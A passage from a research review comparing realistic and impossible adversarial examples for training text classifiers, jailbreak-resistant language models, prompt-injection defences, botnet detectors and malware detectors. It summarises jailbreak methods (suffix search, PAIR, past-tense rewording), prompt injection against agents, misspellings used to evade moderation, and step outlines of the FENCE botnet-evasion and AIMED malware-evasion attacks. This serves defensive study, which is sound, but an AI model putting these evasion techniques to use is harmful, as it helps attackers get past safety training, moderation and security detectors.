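The researchers conclude that synonym attacks reach regions that misspellings do not. They think training on DeepWordBug's misspellings still helps a little because both attacks move texts in similar directions and by about the same distance.

The scores are weaker evidence for this than they appear. The score is a sum that grows with the number of examples, so an attack that succeeds more often would score higher even if its examples were no more spread out. The difference also varies a lot. TextFooler's score is about double DeepWordBug's for offensive tweets, but only 6% higher for inoffensive ones.

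### Do synonyms get past a reader?

The bigger problem is that TextFooler may not be realistic. When Morris and colleagues tested it on people, it often failed to meet their four requirements. They list synonym attacks as meeting all four and character attacks as failing only grammar, but that list records what each kind of attack is supposed to do.

Judges rated whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning of the text on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.28, below the pass mark of 4 ("agree"). In half of the altered texts, a grammar checker found more errors than in the original. Judges who saw a mix of original and altered film reviews told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In one review, TextFooler changed "surprisingly romantic ride" to "surprisingly sappy motorbike". A spelling corrector would not undo this change, because every word is spelled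 correctly.

Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's rules until judges agreed, on average, that the meaning survived. On the Rotten Tomatoes reviews, the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. Most of its earlier successes had relied on word swaps that would not have met the judges' standard.

A larger survey with the same lead author as the hardening study had similar results. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 people original texts and the output of nine word-based attacks. The attacks came from the same software library as those in the hardening study, and Rotten Tomatoes was again one of the datasets.

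| Texts | Readers gave the correct label | Readers suspected a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.78% | 21.43% |
| All nine attacks | 71.86% | 60.33% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |

TextFooler's texts mostly kept their label, with no significant difference from the originals. PWWS did worse, and readers gave about a quarter of its texts the wrong sentiment. If an altered review no longer reads as negative, a model that calls it positive may be right, but its robust accuracy score still falls. Training on such texts also teaches the model to keep the old label when the meaning has changed.

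Other evaluations rated TextFooler more highly. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced it, reported a similarity score of 0.91 out of 1 for film reviews. In *Elephant in the Room* (2020), human raters found its texts slightly more fluent than the originals in one setting, and it did best overall among the attacks compared. Morris and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the question raters were asked. People tend to call two sentences "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed, so Morris and colleagues asked about meaning directly. That seems the better question when an attacker needs the message to keep its meaning.

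Evidence also conflicts on whether TextFooler's examples are good training material. Morris and colleagues added 7,382 of them to the film reviews, trained BERT from five different random starting points, and found no significant change in robustness. In the hardening study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, training on the same kind of example tripled robust accuracy on the same dataset. The training methods may account for this, since Morris and colleagues used one fixed batch of examples while Dyrmishi and colleagues made new ones for every epoch. But Morris and colleagues also saw robustness vary a good deal between random starts, and the hardening study gives only one score for each model. Its smaller differences may therefore be due to chance, though a gap of 24 points is less likely to be.

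### How people misspell on purpose

Whether a text has to look unaltered depends on who reads it. A fake review fails if customers suspect a machine wrote it, but a person posting abuse often doesn't care whether the spelling looks odd, as long as the target understands the message.

People do misspell words to get past moderation. TikTok users write "le$bean" for "lesbian" because they fear the platform will suppress the correct word, according to *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024). *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik et al., 2026), which used about 2 million chat messages from the gaming platform, found that users turn to altered spellings, among other tricks, after the filter blocks their messages.

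Annotators for *MTTM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) read 2,000 messages from public datasets and judged 1,476 of them toxic. They judged that the writers had altered 121 of the toxic messages, about 8%, to evade moderation. The researchers also argue that the usual word-swapping attacks are poor tests of moderation software, because most of the resulting texts still contain the toxic words. For a dataset like Tweet Offensive, the ranking of realism may therefore be reversed, with misspellings more realistic than synonym swaps, because moderators actually encounter misspellings while synonym swapping is mainly a research tool.

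This doesn't make DeepWordBug realistic, because people don't misspell words the way it does. For *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022), Le, Lee and colleagues collected more than 600,000 altered spellings from about 18 million texts, mostly online posts and comments. They grouped words by sound, treating look-alike characters such as "0" and "o" as the same letter, and kept those that differed by only a few characters. Examples include "republikan", "dirrrty" and "democRATs". People stretch words, hyphenate them, or capitalize part of a word to make a point, and they rely on readers to recognize the original word by its sound.

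The researchers then generated every variant that DeepWordBug could make of some offensive words and searched for them in real comments. None of the 31 variants had been used by at least 50 different people on Reddit. In 34 million news comments, they found 0.27% of about 19,000 variants. The rates were higher for TextBugger, an attack designed to imitate human typing errors, at 51.6% on Reddit and 7.1% in the news comments. The DeepWordBug figures may not apply fully to the hardening study, because Le and colleagues describe a version that substitutes look-alike characters, while "pKorly" contains an ordinary letter.

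Cleaning software also protects much better against DeepWordBug's misspellings than against human ones. DeepWordBug fooled an unprotected BERT on 50% to 68% of texts across three datasets of toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying, but on 6% at most after a simple program converted look-alike characters back to normal letters. An attack using the human spellings succeeded on 71% to 82% of texts before cleaning, and still on 60% to 65% after the same cleaning and a spelling-correction model. The spell-check test was therefore a reasonable way to rule out DeepWordBug, but it doesn't rule out misspelling in general. Ye and Le (2023), in *NoisyHate*, likewise report that real human alterations still fool current classifiers, and warn that machine-made ones may not capture all their traits.

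The hardening study compared unrealistic character changes with supposedly realistic word changes, so its models differed in both the realism and the kind of change they trained on. Image models were protected mainly against the kind of change they trained on, and the same could explain much of the gap between the text models. Separating the effect of realism from that of the kind of change would require training a model on DeepWordBug and testing it against human misspellings, which neither Dyrmishi and colleagues nor Le and colleagues did.

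Le and colleagues tested training on human misspellings. They fine-tuned BERT on spellings from a separate collection of news comments, so that the defender had no access to the attacker's list. This cut the success rate of the human-spelling attack from 71–82% to 30–41%. After Wang and colleagues retrained on alterations modelled on the ones in their sample, at most 5.9% of their test cases got through, but those cases came from the same generator as the training examples. Le and colleagues found that training on human spellings alone protected much less against a harder attack, which could choose between human spellings and TextBugger's artificial typos. On toxic comments, it lowered that attack's success rate only from 82% to 72%.

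## Language models: training on perturbations that no text produces

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to answer one anyway. The synonym and misspelling attacks had to change the model's label without changing the text's meaning, but someone writing a jailbreak can reword the request completely or add any amount of text.

Searching for adversarial text is slow because a word can't be changed gradually into another word. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that an established method that trains on real text needs 2,570 passes through the model to find one adversarial prompt. Shifting the model's internal numbers instead takes 20 passes, but the shifted numbers usually don't correspond to any sentence.

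### The space between words

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token's embedding, a fixed vector, in a table. The layers of the network transform these vectors step by step, producing intermediate results called hidden activations. An attacker who types text can supply only embeddings from the table, while a developer with access to the model can supply any vector.

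The gaps between token embeddings can be much larger than the perturbations researchers study. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured the distance from each of the 30,522 token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a very small language model, to its nearest neighbour. The median distance was 0.106 and the smallest was 0.030, while the paper's perturbations were 0.001 to 0.002. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) matched perturbed embeddings to the closest real tokens and got the original tokens back, even though the perturbations had substantially changed the vectors.

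The containment argument, that a model robust to every change in a region is robust to the real attacks inside it, is little help here because jailbreaks fall outside the region used in training. The training perturbation moves the vectors of the existing tokens slightly, while a jailbreak adds tokens or replaces most of them. If this training protects against real attack prompts, what the model learned must generalize beyond that region.

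### One step of continuous adversarial training

Xhonneux and colleagues call their method continuous adversarial training (CAT). Each training example consists of a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $\hat{y}$ and a safe answer $y$, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that". One step works as follows:

1. Look up the embeddings of the request and add a small perturbation $\delta$ to them.
2. With the model's parameters fixed, adjust $\delta$ to make the harmful answer more likely. Do this ten times, and keep the change to each token within a budget of 5% to 10% of the average size of an embedding.
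3. Update the parameters so that the model, given the perturbed request, is more likely to produce the safe answer and less likely to produce the harmful one.
4. In the same update, train on ordinary conversations to preserve helpfulness.

With $f_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to request $x$, and $(x_u, y_u)$ for an ordinary request and its answer, the update minimizes the average of

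$$-\log f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) \;+\; \log f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta) \;-\; \log f_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)$$

The first term rewards refusal, the second penalizes the harmful answer, and the third rewards helpfulness. Without the third term, a model can score well by refusing everything. A variant called CAPO drops the ordinary conversations and instead penalizes the model for drifting from its original behaviour.

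### Results against real prompts

Xhonneux and colleagues wanted to replace R2D2, a training method that Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *HarmBench*, a test suite for jailbreaks. R2D2 searches for strings of tokens that make the model comply when added to the end of a harmful request, then trains the model on the results. These suffixes are realistic in that anyone can type them, but they are unreadable. As Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) note in *SecPO*, software that flags improbable text can easily stop them.

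Training on suffixes protected mainly against suffix attacks. In the *HarmBench* tests, suffix search never succeeded against the R2D2 model, but PAIR and TAP, two attacks in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request, succeeded on 58.5% and 68.3% of requests.

Xhonneux and colleagues trained five open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on perturbed embeddings and attacked them with real text. Average robustness rose considerably for every model. The PAIR attack succeeded on 10% of requests against Zephyr-7B trained with CAT, compared with 40% against the version trained with R2D2. PAIR still succeeded often against Phi-3-Mini and Mistral-7B trained with CAT, though Phi-3-Mini trained with CAPO resisted every attack in the main test. CAPO training without perturbations did not make Gemma more robust, so the gain came from the perturbations rather than from extra practice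 at refusing.

They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under suffix attacks, and suggest that the first can serve as a proxy for the second. They compared only versions of Gemma, and their p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation that high would give with only four models. The result provides little evidence about other models, or about attacks that rewrite the request.

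CAPO and CAT are more efficient than R2D2, but how much more depends on the measure. In total, R2D2 training took 299 times as many passes through the network as CAPO. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) estimates the rental cost of training Zephyr-7B at $192 with R2D2 and $20 with CAT, a factor of about ten.

Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2 had learned to refuse requests partly because of their grammar. The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands, and the model refused "Tell me a story" but would answer a dangerous request that was phrased politely. CAT models refused far fewer of 40 harmless commands in the same style than R2D2 did, but those commands are an easy test. On XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests designed to catch overcautious models, Dékány and colleagues found that the released CAT version of Zephyr answered 50.8%, compared with 98.8%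 for the original model and 33.6% for R2D2. Some of CAT's resistance to jailbreaks may therefore be a general tendency to refuse.

### Perturbing hidden activations

Latent adversarial training applies perturbations deeper in the network, to its hidden activations. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) use this approach because the deeper layers represent concepts in a more compressed and abstract form. A single change there might have the same effect as many different prompts, including ones nobody has thought of. They used the method to remove trojans (harmful behaviours that a hidden trigger sets off) and to defend against kinds of attack they had left out of training.

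In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) aimed the perturbation at a specific harmful answer, as CAT does, and applied it at four layers spread through the network. They also perturbed the embeddings, and compared the result with plain refusal training, which uses the same kind of loss on unaltered requests. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Llama 3 8B.

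| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With both perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker supplies the start of the answer | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| Suffix search | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Rewriting by a second model (PAIR) | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |

Plain refusal training accounted for most of the improvement against the first two attacks, whereas in the Gemma experiment training without perturbations didn't help. Adding perturbations cut the remaining successful attacks by at least half, and only the perturbations helped against PAIR. Because the researchers added both kinds of perturbation to Llama 3 at once, these figures don't show how much the hidden-layer perturbations contributed.

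The final model answered 99.8% of the harmless requests that the researchers generated. When Dékány and colleagues tested the released Llama 3 version on XSTest, it answered 63.6%. When they retrained the model with the published code, at least one of their attacks succeeded on 67.5% of harmful requests, compared with 40% for the released version.

In the one test available, attackers who adapted to a defence of this kind did better against it, but not dramatically better. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) trains a correction to hidden activations using simulated jailbroken activations and no real jailbreaks. On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, suffix search succeeded 7.1% of the time when the attacker ignored the defence, 12.55% when the search ran against the defended model, and 15.54% when the attacker could also exploit the correction's inner workings.

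### Real text, impossible vectors, or both

Dékány and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. Besides CAT and R2D2, they trained models on harmful requests that another language model had paraphrased, using one of 40 persuasion strategies for each. Their method, MixAT, adds the embedding perturbation to a paraphrase, so each small perturbation starts from a real adversarial prompt. DualAT uses both kinds of example but keeps them separate.

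The table shows results for Zephyr-7B, in percent. "Any attack" is the share of harmful requests for which at least one tested attack worked, and the last column is the share of XSTest requests the model answered.

| Training | Paraphrases | PAIR | Suffix search | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.5 | 97.5 | 85.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| Suffixes (R2D2) | 65.0 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 77.5 | 33.6 |
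| Paraphrases | 2.5 | 15.0 | 55.0 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| Embeddings (CAT, retrained) | 25.0 | 55.0 | 12.5 | 67.5 | 50.0 |
| Both, separately (DualAT) | 2.5 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 22.5 | 47.2 |
| Both, combined (MixAT) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 74.0 |

Training on each kind of real text protected best against its own kind of attack. Training on embedding perturbations, which resemble neither kind, came second in both cases, beating suffix training against paraphrases and paraphrase training against suffixes. No single kind of training was enough against an attacker who tries every attack, and the ranking of the methods varied by model. On Llama 3 8B, at least one attack succeeded on 82.5% of requests after embedding training (CAT) and on 70% after paraphrase training. On the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the figures were 82.5% and 100%.

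Combining the two worked much better on all four models in the main comparison. MixAT reduced the "any attack" rate to between 7.5% and 25%. The tests used only 40 harmful requests, though, so each one counts for 2.5 percentage points. MixAT's effect on helpfulness was less consistent. Zephyr answered more harmless requests after MixAT than after CAT, but Llama 3 answered only 40% after MixAT, compared with 48.4% after CAT and 84.4% after paraphrase training.

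Realistic examples can also be cheap. Generating paraphrases cost less than a dollar per run, and paraphrase training on Zephyr cost about $9 in total. This was less than half the cost of CAT, mostly because CAT used more training steps, each of which took a similar amount of time. Suffixes are also real text, but they were more expensive. Making them 10% of MixAT's training examples reduced the "any attack" rate on Zephyr from 15% to 7.5%, but raised the estimated cost on the same hardware from $10.60 to $80.20.

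The PAIR column needs caution because two papers rank the models in opposite order. Xhonneux and colleagues measured a success rate of 40% against the R2D2 model and 10% against their own. Dékány and colleagues measured 7.5% against R2D2 and 42.5% against the released CAT model. PAIR's strength depends on which language model does the rewriting and how long it may keep trying, so a 30-point advantage for one kind of training on this attack may not hold under different settings.

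### Ordinary language that still gets through

All these methods start from a fixed list of harmful requests. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that the fixed list limits the methods more than the realism of the perturbations does. The methods find the worst point near each listed request, but they don't supply new ways of asking. Models that resist elaborate attacks can still comply when someone translates the request or puts it in the past tense.

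The researchers generated new prompts with a diffusion language model, which can fill in a missing prompt when given the answer. They kept the 16 most effective prompts for each harmful behaviour and applied embedding perturbations to them. The table gives attack success rates in percent against Llama 3 8B on 100 harmful behaviours from a different collection. In the "random alterations" attack, the attacker tries many random changes to the request.

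| Training | Suffix search | Random alterations | Generated prompts | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 39 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| Embeddings (CAT) | 4 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| MixAT with suffixes | 4 | 2 | 77 | 77 |
| Generated prompts only | 20 | 88 | 23 | 88 |
| Generated prompts and embeddings | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 |

CAT, which trains on embedding perturbations, stopped every attack that used random alterations but did little against generated prompts. Training only on generated prompts had the opposite result. The overall figure of 36% is therefore good evidence that the two methods complement each other.

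This result is weaker evidence that the method resists natural language in general. The same technique produced the generated prompts in both training and the test, so the model had an advantage that MixAT lacked. Against the other attacks in the study, MixAT did about as well as the new method or slightly better.

A natural prompt was also not necessarily useful for training. When the researchers trained on the 16 least effective generated prompts instead of the 16 most effective, the model withstood 39% of generated-prompt attacks instead of 78%, with the models compared at equal helpfulness. With a single effective prompt per behaviour, it withstood 46%. Object detectors had likewise gained little from training on patches that didn't exploit their weaknesses.

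### Detecting and ignoring planted instructions

Some language models work as agents, which read web pages or emails and carry out tasks for a user. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in that material. The attack has to be text that the agent will read and follow, but researchers have again tried to defend against it by training models on vectors that match no text.

Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, built a small classifier that removes suspicious sentences before the agent sees them. The classifier receives two vectors for each sentence, one representing the sentence alone and the other representing how much it changes the meaning of the surrounding text and the user's request. The researchers trained it on two kinds of adversarial examples. They made the first kind by shifting the vectors directly,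 within a fixed limit, so that a malicious sentence looks harmless. They made the second by having a language model paraphrase the malicious sentence, then computing the vectors from the new text.

They tested both versions with an attack that neither had been trained on, which rewrites its instructions based on the defended agent's behavior. The two gave nearly the same trade-off between security and usefulness, though paraphrases usually preserved slightly more usefulness. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks, the detector without adversarial training cut the attack success rate from 52.5% to 8%. Hardening could lower it the rest of the way to zero, with a modest drop in completed tasks. On banking tasks, hardening barely reduced usefulness, but on tasks involving the software site GitHub, it reduced usefulness considerably and added little security.

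This is one of the clearest cases of impossible examples matching realistic ones, but the realistic examples were weak because the language model wrote its paraphrases without checking whether they fooled the detector. Chen and colleagues show that realistic text can be much stronger when someone searches for it. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to ignore injected instructions, and for every training example an attacking language model made 240 attempts to find wording that worked against the current version of the model.

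They compared the new model with Meta-SecAlign, a defence that trains on simple injections from a fixed template. The two looked equally good against similarly simple attacks, which succeeded 1.4% and 1.8% of the time. Three adaptive attacks that neither had trained on succeeded 7% to 12.3% of the time against the new model and 84.6% to 95.1% of the time against Meta-SecAlign. Both defences used real text, so realism can't explain the gap. Part of it comes from the stronger examples and part from a new training loss, which by itself reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks by a factor of 2.4 to 4.6.

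Chen and colleagues also tried perturbing embeddings instead of searching over text, and report that this was faster but not effective. This conflicts with the result for the detector, possibly because the detector's vectors summarize whole sentences, so a small shift in one may resemble a change of wording. A shift in a single token's embedding does not resemble any text an attacker could write.

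The search took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors, but a developer may need to do it only once. The researchers saved the injections and used them to train Qwen3.6-27B, a model more than three times as large, in 7 hours on 8 processors. The three adaptive attacks then succeeded on 1.8% to 13.3% of examples. Saved examples don't always work this well. When Dékány and colleagues generated all of MixAT's adversarial examples in advance on the untrained Llama 3, the "any attack" rate rose from 25% to 52.5%. The injections used to train Qwen came from attacks on a model that was already learning to resist them, which may have made them harder and therefore more useful.

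## Botnet traffic: the case where impossible examples worked fully

A botnet is a group of infected computers that one operator controls remotely. Detectors look for infected machines by measuring the traffic each computer sends and receives. An operator who wants to evade detection can change those measurements only by sending different traffic.

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether training a botnet detector on measurements that no traffic could produce would help it resist realistic attacks. Detectors trained this way resisted those attacks as well as detectors trained on realistic examples did, whereas text classifiers had gained only part of the available protection from impossible examples.

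### From connections to 756 numbers

The data come from CTU-13, a set of 13 traffic recordings from a Czech university. They contain normal campus traffic and traffic from machines known to be infected. A monitoring program called Zeek writes one log line per connection, with the addresses and ports at each end, the duration, and the packets and bytes sent each way. (A port is a number that indicates which service a connection is for, such as 443 for encrypted web pages.)

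In *FENCE*, Chernikova and Oprea (2019) grouped these log lines into one-minute windows and by port, using 17 common ports. For each port they computed the total, minimum and maximum of the bytes, packets and durations, and counted the connections of each type, which gave 756 features per record. Their best neural network reached an F1 score (a measure that accounts for both missed botnets and false alarms) of 0.97 on these features, compared with 0.70 on single connections.

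Summarizing the connections improves detection, but it also makes the features depend on one another. If an infected machine sends one more packet, the total packets, the total bytes and perhaps the maximum must change too. A packet holds at most 1,500 bytes, so the number of packets limits the number of bytes. Simonetto and colleagues identified 360 such relationships and 324 features that the attacker can't change. The other 432 features describe traffic that the infected machine sends.

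### How FENCE keeps a record possible

FENCE is a gradient attack, like PGD, but it changes related features together. Chernikova and Oprea assume that the operator controls both the infected machine and a server outside the network. The operator can add connections between them but leaves existing ones alone, so the botnet keeps working. The attack goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient for every feature the attacker can change, and pick the one with the largest gradient.
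2. Find that feature's family, which consists of all the features for the same port, and add a fixed number of connections on that port.
3. Change the number of packets sent in the direction that makes the record look more benign.
4. Update the rest of the family to match. Keep the bytes and duration within what that many packets allow, and recompute the minimum and maximum.
5. If the record is now too far from the original, halve the step and try again until it fits the budget.
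6. Repeat until the detector calls the record benign or the attack runs out of rounds, then convert the added traffic back into log lines.

In one example, FENCE disguised a botnet record by adding 12 connections on port 443. The log line shown has 87 packets of 1,292 bytes. At an $\ell_2$ distance of 16, FENCE made the detector miss 99% of the botnet records it had previously caught.

When Dyrmishi and colleagues checked examples from FENCE and PGD against the known constraints, all of FENCE's satisfied them and none of PGD's did.

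Repairing impossible examples afterwards doesn't work well. Chernikova and Oprea tried it on a second task, detecting malicious web domains, by running a standard unconstrained attack and then correcting the dependent features. Only 2 of 412 examples still fooled the detector, while FENCE succeeded on 98.3% at the same distance. The solver that Simonetto and colleagues used on PGD's botnet examples failed in much the same way.

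Penalizing PGD for violating constraints is not enough either. Simonetto and colleagues tried this with C-PGD, which subtracts a penalty for each violated constraint from the loss it maximizes. C-PGD produced no successful botnet examples. They attribute this to conflicts among hundreds of penalties.

### PGD training against FENCE attacks

Dyrmishi and colleagues built separate detectors for three botnets, Neris, Rbot and Virut, using the network design from the FENCE paper. Each botnet appears in at least two recordings, so the researchers could train and test on different ones. For each botnet, they compared an undefended detector with one adversarially trained using PGD and another using FENCE.

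The adversarial training lasted ten epochs, with five attack steps per example and an $\ell_2$ budget of 12. The researchers then attacked every detector with 100 steps of FENCE. The table gives robust accuracy and clean performance, both in percent. Clean performance is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the detector ranks a random botnet record as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing would give 50%.

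| Botnet | Training | Clean AUC | Robust accuracy against FENCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | No defence | 97.54 | 0.00 |
| Neris | PGD | 97.30 | 100 |
| Neris | FENCE | 96.61 | 100 |
| Rbot | No defence | 63.52 | 84.85 |
| Rbot | PGD | 63.52 | 100 |
| Rbot | FENCE | 59.64 | 100 |
| Virut | No defence | 79.96 | 70.84 |
| Virut | PGD | 78.75 | 100 |
| Virut | FENCE | 71.91 | 100 |

Neris provides the best evidence because FENCE evaded its undefended detector every time, while the undefended Rbot and Virut detectors already resisted most attacks. The detector hardened with PGD had not trained on FENCE, unlike the other hardened detector, so familiarity with the test attack can't explain its success.

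PGD training also did less damage to clean performance. It lowered AUC by at most 1.2 points, while FENCE training lowered it by 0.9 points for Neris, 3.9 for Rbot and 8.1 for Virut. Bostani and colleagues found that realistic examples help preserve clean performance in Android malware detection, but here they reduced it more than PGD examples did for Rbot and Virut.

One reason may be that Dyrmishi and colleagues modified PGD to stop as soon as it fooled the detector, to protect the detector's performance on clean data. FENCE moved the Neris and Virut records about four times as far on average as the modified PGD did. Training on FENCE's examples may therefore have forced the detector to flag records that looked much more like normal traffic.

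### The weakness both attacks found

To explain why PGD training worked, the researchers compared the features that the two attacks changed. PGD changed every feature that an attacker can change, most of them slightly. FENCE left most features unchanged and made large changes to only two. Both attacks made their largest change to feature 591, which records the total bytes sent from port 443.

The detector had apparently learned to treat heavy traffic on port 443 as a sign of a normal computer. PGD exploited that weakness while making hundreds of small changes that broke the rules of network traffic. Training on PGD's examples could still teach the detector to stop relying on that port. The two attacks also moved records in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.97.

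This explanation fits Chernikova and Oprea's original results, in which FENCE changed ports 443 and 80 most often. But the hardening study didn't test it directly. The researchers could have trained a detector on examples that changed only feature 591, or removed the feature and rerun the attacks. In two-dimensional plots of the Neris data, the PGD and FENCE examples formed separate clusters, but the distance between them varied with the plot settings, so the plots don't show whether the two attacks reached neighbouring regions.

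### What a score of 100 can hide

Robust accuracy in this experiment covers only disguised botnet records, so a detector that flagged every record would score 100. AUC doesn't rule this out, because it depends only on how the detector ranks records. Raising every record's suspicion score by the same amount would leave the AUC unchanged but push more records, both normal and malicious, over the alarm threshold.

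False alarms matter a lot here because botnet records are rare. They make up 0.74% of the Neris and Virut data and 0.25% of the Rbot data. About 400 of the roughly 55,000 records in the Neris test set are botnet traffic. A detector that flagged 5% of the normal records would raise about 2,700 false alarms. The study doesn't report how many normal records its hardened detectors flagged.

Adversarial training could plausibly raise that number. On the domain task, Chernikova and Oprea found that detectors were easier to evade when malicious examples were rarer in training, and they suggest that such detectors lean toward answering "benign". Adding disguised botnet records labeled "botnet" might work partly by correcting that bias, in which case their realism would matter less. The hardening study had no detector trained on randomly altered botnet records, which would have helped separate the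 two effects.

The Rbot result adds little because the detector was weak to begin with. The undefended detector had an AUC of 63.5%, only moderately better than guessing at telling botnet traffic from normal traffic, and neither kind of training improved this. Making a detector better at catching disguised botnets is of limited use if it often misses undisguised ones.

The perfect scores may also be inexact. The paper's text reports a 96% increase in robust accuracy from PGD training and a 95.30% increase from FENCE training, and later gives the robust accuracy achieved as 99.70%. The table lists 100 for all six hardened detectors. These figures can't all describe the same result, though they all suggest strong protection.

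The detectors tied at 100, so the result also doesn't show which would resist a stronger attack better. The study reports only one budget, 12, and an operator can easily send more traffic than that allows.

FENCE changes numbers and writes log lines instead of sending traffic, so its realism depends on its rules being complete. Dyrmishi and colleagues knew of no attack on botnet detectors that edits the traffic itself.

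On the domain task, one of FENCE's examples raised a domain's registration age from 349 to 3,616. If the unit is days, an attacker would have to wait about nine years to make that change. Chernikova and Oprea acknowledge that it may cost too much and suggest making the feature unchangeable. The port 443 attack is much more practical, since it only requires sending extra data.

Attackers may not need to know the detector's gradients either. *Adv-Bot* (2023) describes a way to disguise botnet traffic without access to the detector's inner workings. According to its abstract, this can fool machine-learning detectors even under many practical constraints.

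### Other attacks on the same traffic

FENCE follows gradients, and a detector that withstands a gradient attack can still fail against another kind of search. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, tested three gradient attacks on five types of neural network trained on CTU-13 data. None of them lowered any network's accuracy, even the researchers' own improved attack, CAPGD, which adapts its step size and repairs some broken constraints after every step. (FENCE did succeed on this dataset, but the budgets, 12 and 0.5, are probably not on the same scale.)

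The researchers then combined CAPGD with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered records and repeatedly mixes and mutates the best ones. In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) used the combined attack to compare more than 200 models on botnet traffic and four other tasks. The table gives the CTU-13 results in percent.

| Network | Undefended, no attack | Undefended, attacked | Hardened, no attack | Hardened, attacked |
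|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.1 | 95.1 |
| RLN | 97.8 | 94.1 | 97.3 | 97.1 |
| VIME | 95.1 | 40.8 | 95.1 | 94.0 |
| TabNet | 96.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The undefended networks classified unaltered records about equally well, but the attack had no effect on two of them and defeated TabNet completely. Dyrmishi and colleagues used only one network design, so their result might have been quite different with another design.

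Adversarial training protected VIME well but left TabNet with very low scores. These scores appear to count only botnet records, because a model that labeled every record benign would be right on more than 99% of the full data. If so, the adversarially trained TabNet missed nearly all botnet traffic, and the other scores, like those in the hardening study, don't measure false alarms.

The benchmark compares hardened models with undefended ones, but doesn't test whether training on realistic examples works better than training on impossible ones. It does show the risk of relying on a single budget. A hardened TabNet for detecting phishing addresses scored 91.8% at the standard budget of 0.5 and 0% at a budget of 5.

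The study also offers indirect evidence that training data need not be realistic. The researchers added synthetic records to adversarial training, and Cutmix, the simplest method of generating them, most often gave the best robustness. Cutmix takes half the features from one record and half from another of the same class without keeping related features consistent, so many of the mixed records were probably impossible. However, it was best in only 7 of 20 combinations of network and task.

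Training on realistic examples can also defend against the genetic search. In a 2021 study, Simonetto and colleagues retrained a botnet detector on examples generated by their genetic search, and the search's success rate fell from 100% to 0.8%. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested their PGD-trained detectors only against FENCE, so we don't know whether PGD training would also protect against the genetic search.

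Even examples that obey every known constraint can be poor training material. For loan applications, Simonetto and colleagues retrained one model on examples from C-PGD and another on examples from the genetic algorithm. Both sets contained the same number of examples, made from the same original applications, and every example satisfied the constraints. The table shows each attack's success rate (%) after retraining.

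| Training | Attacked with C-PGD | Attacked with the genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 9.85 | 97.48 |
| C-PGD | 8.78 | 94.90 |
| Genetic algorithm | 2.70 | 85.20 |

The genetic algorithm's examples protected better against both attacks, even against C-PGD, which the other model had trained on. The genetic algorithm searches much more widely than C-PGD, and it probably found weaknesses that C-PGD missed. Realism and familiarity with the test attack can't explain the difference.

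## Windows malware: the case where impossible examples did nothing

PGD training fully protected botnet detectors against FENCE, but when Dyrmishi and colleagues made the same comparison on Windows malware, none of their three sources of impossible examples gave measurable protection. When they trained the detector on altered malware that still ran, it stopped most of the attacks that had fooled the undefended version. Results from later studies of other Windows detectors are less clear. In one, a detector trained on broken programs was more robust overall than detectors trained on working ones, though it also had other advantages.

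### Evolving a file that still runs

The realistic attack, AIMED, edits the malicious file itself. It is a genetic algorithm and needs no knowledge of the detector's inner workings. In outline, it works like this:

1. Make several variants of the file, with ten small edits in each. More edits would break more files.
2. Run the variants in a sandbox to see which ones still work.
3. Compute the features of the working variants and ask the detector whether they are malicious.
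4. Score the variants on whether they work, whether they fool the detector, how similar they are to the original, and how many generations they took.
5. Breed the next generation from the best variants and start again.

Everything AIMED delivers has therefore run as a real program. The sandbox check doesn't prove that the malware still does all it did before.

### Evolving a list of numbers

One of the unrealistic attacks was MoEvA2, the genetic algorithm that Simonetto and colleagues had used on botnet and loan data. It evolves feature vectors without modifying any files. Its score for each vector combines the size of the change, the detector's output, and how well the vector satisfies the domain constraints.

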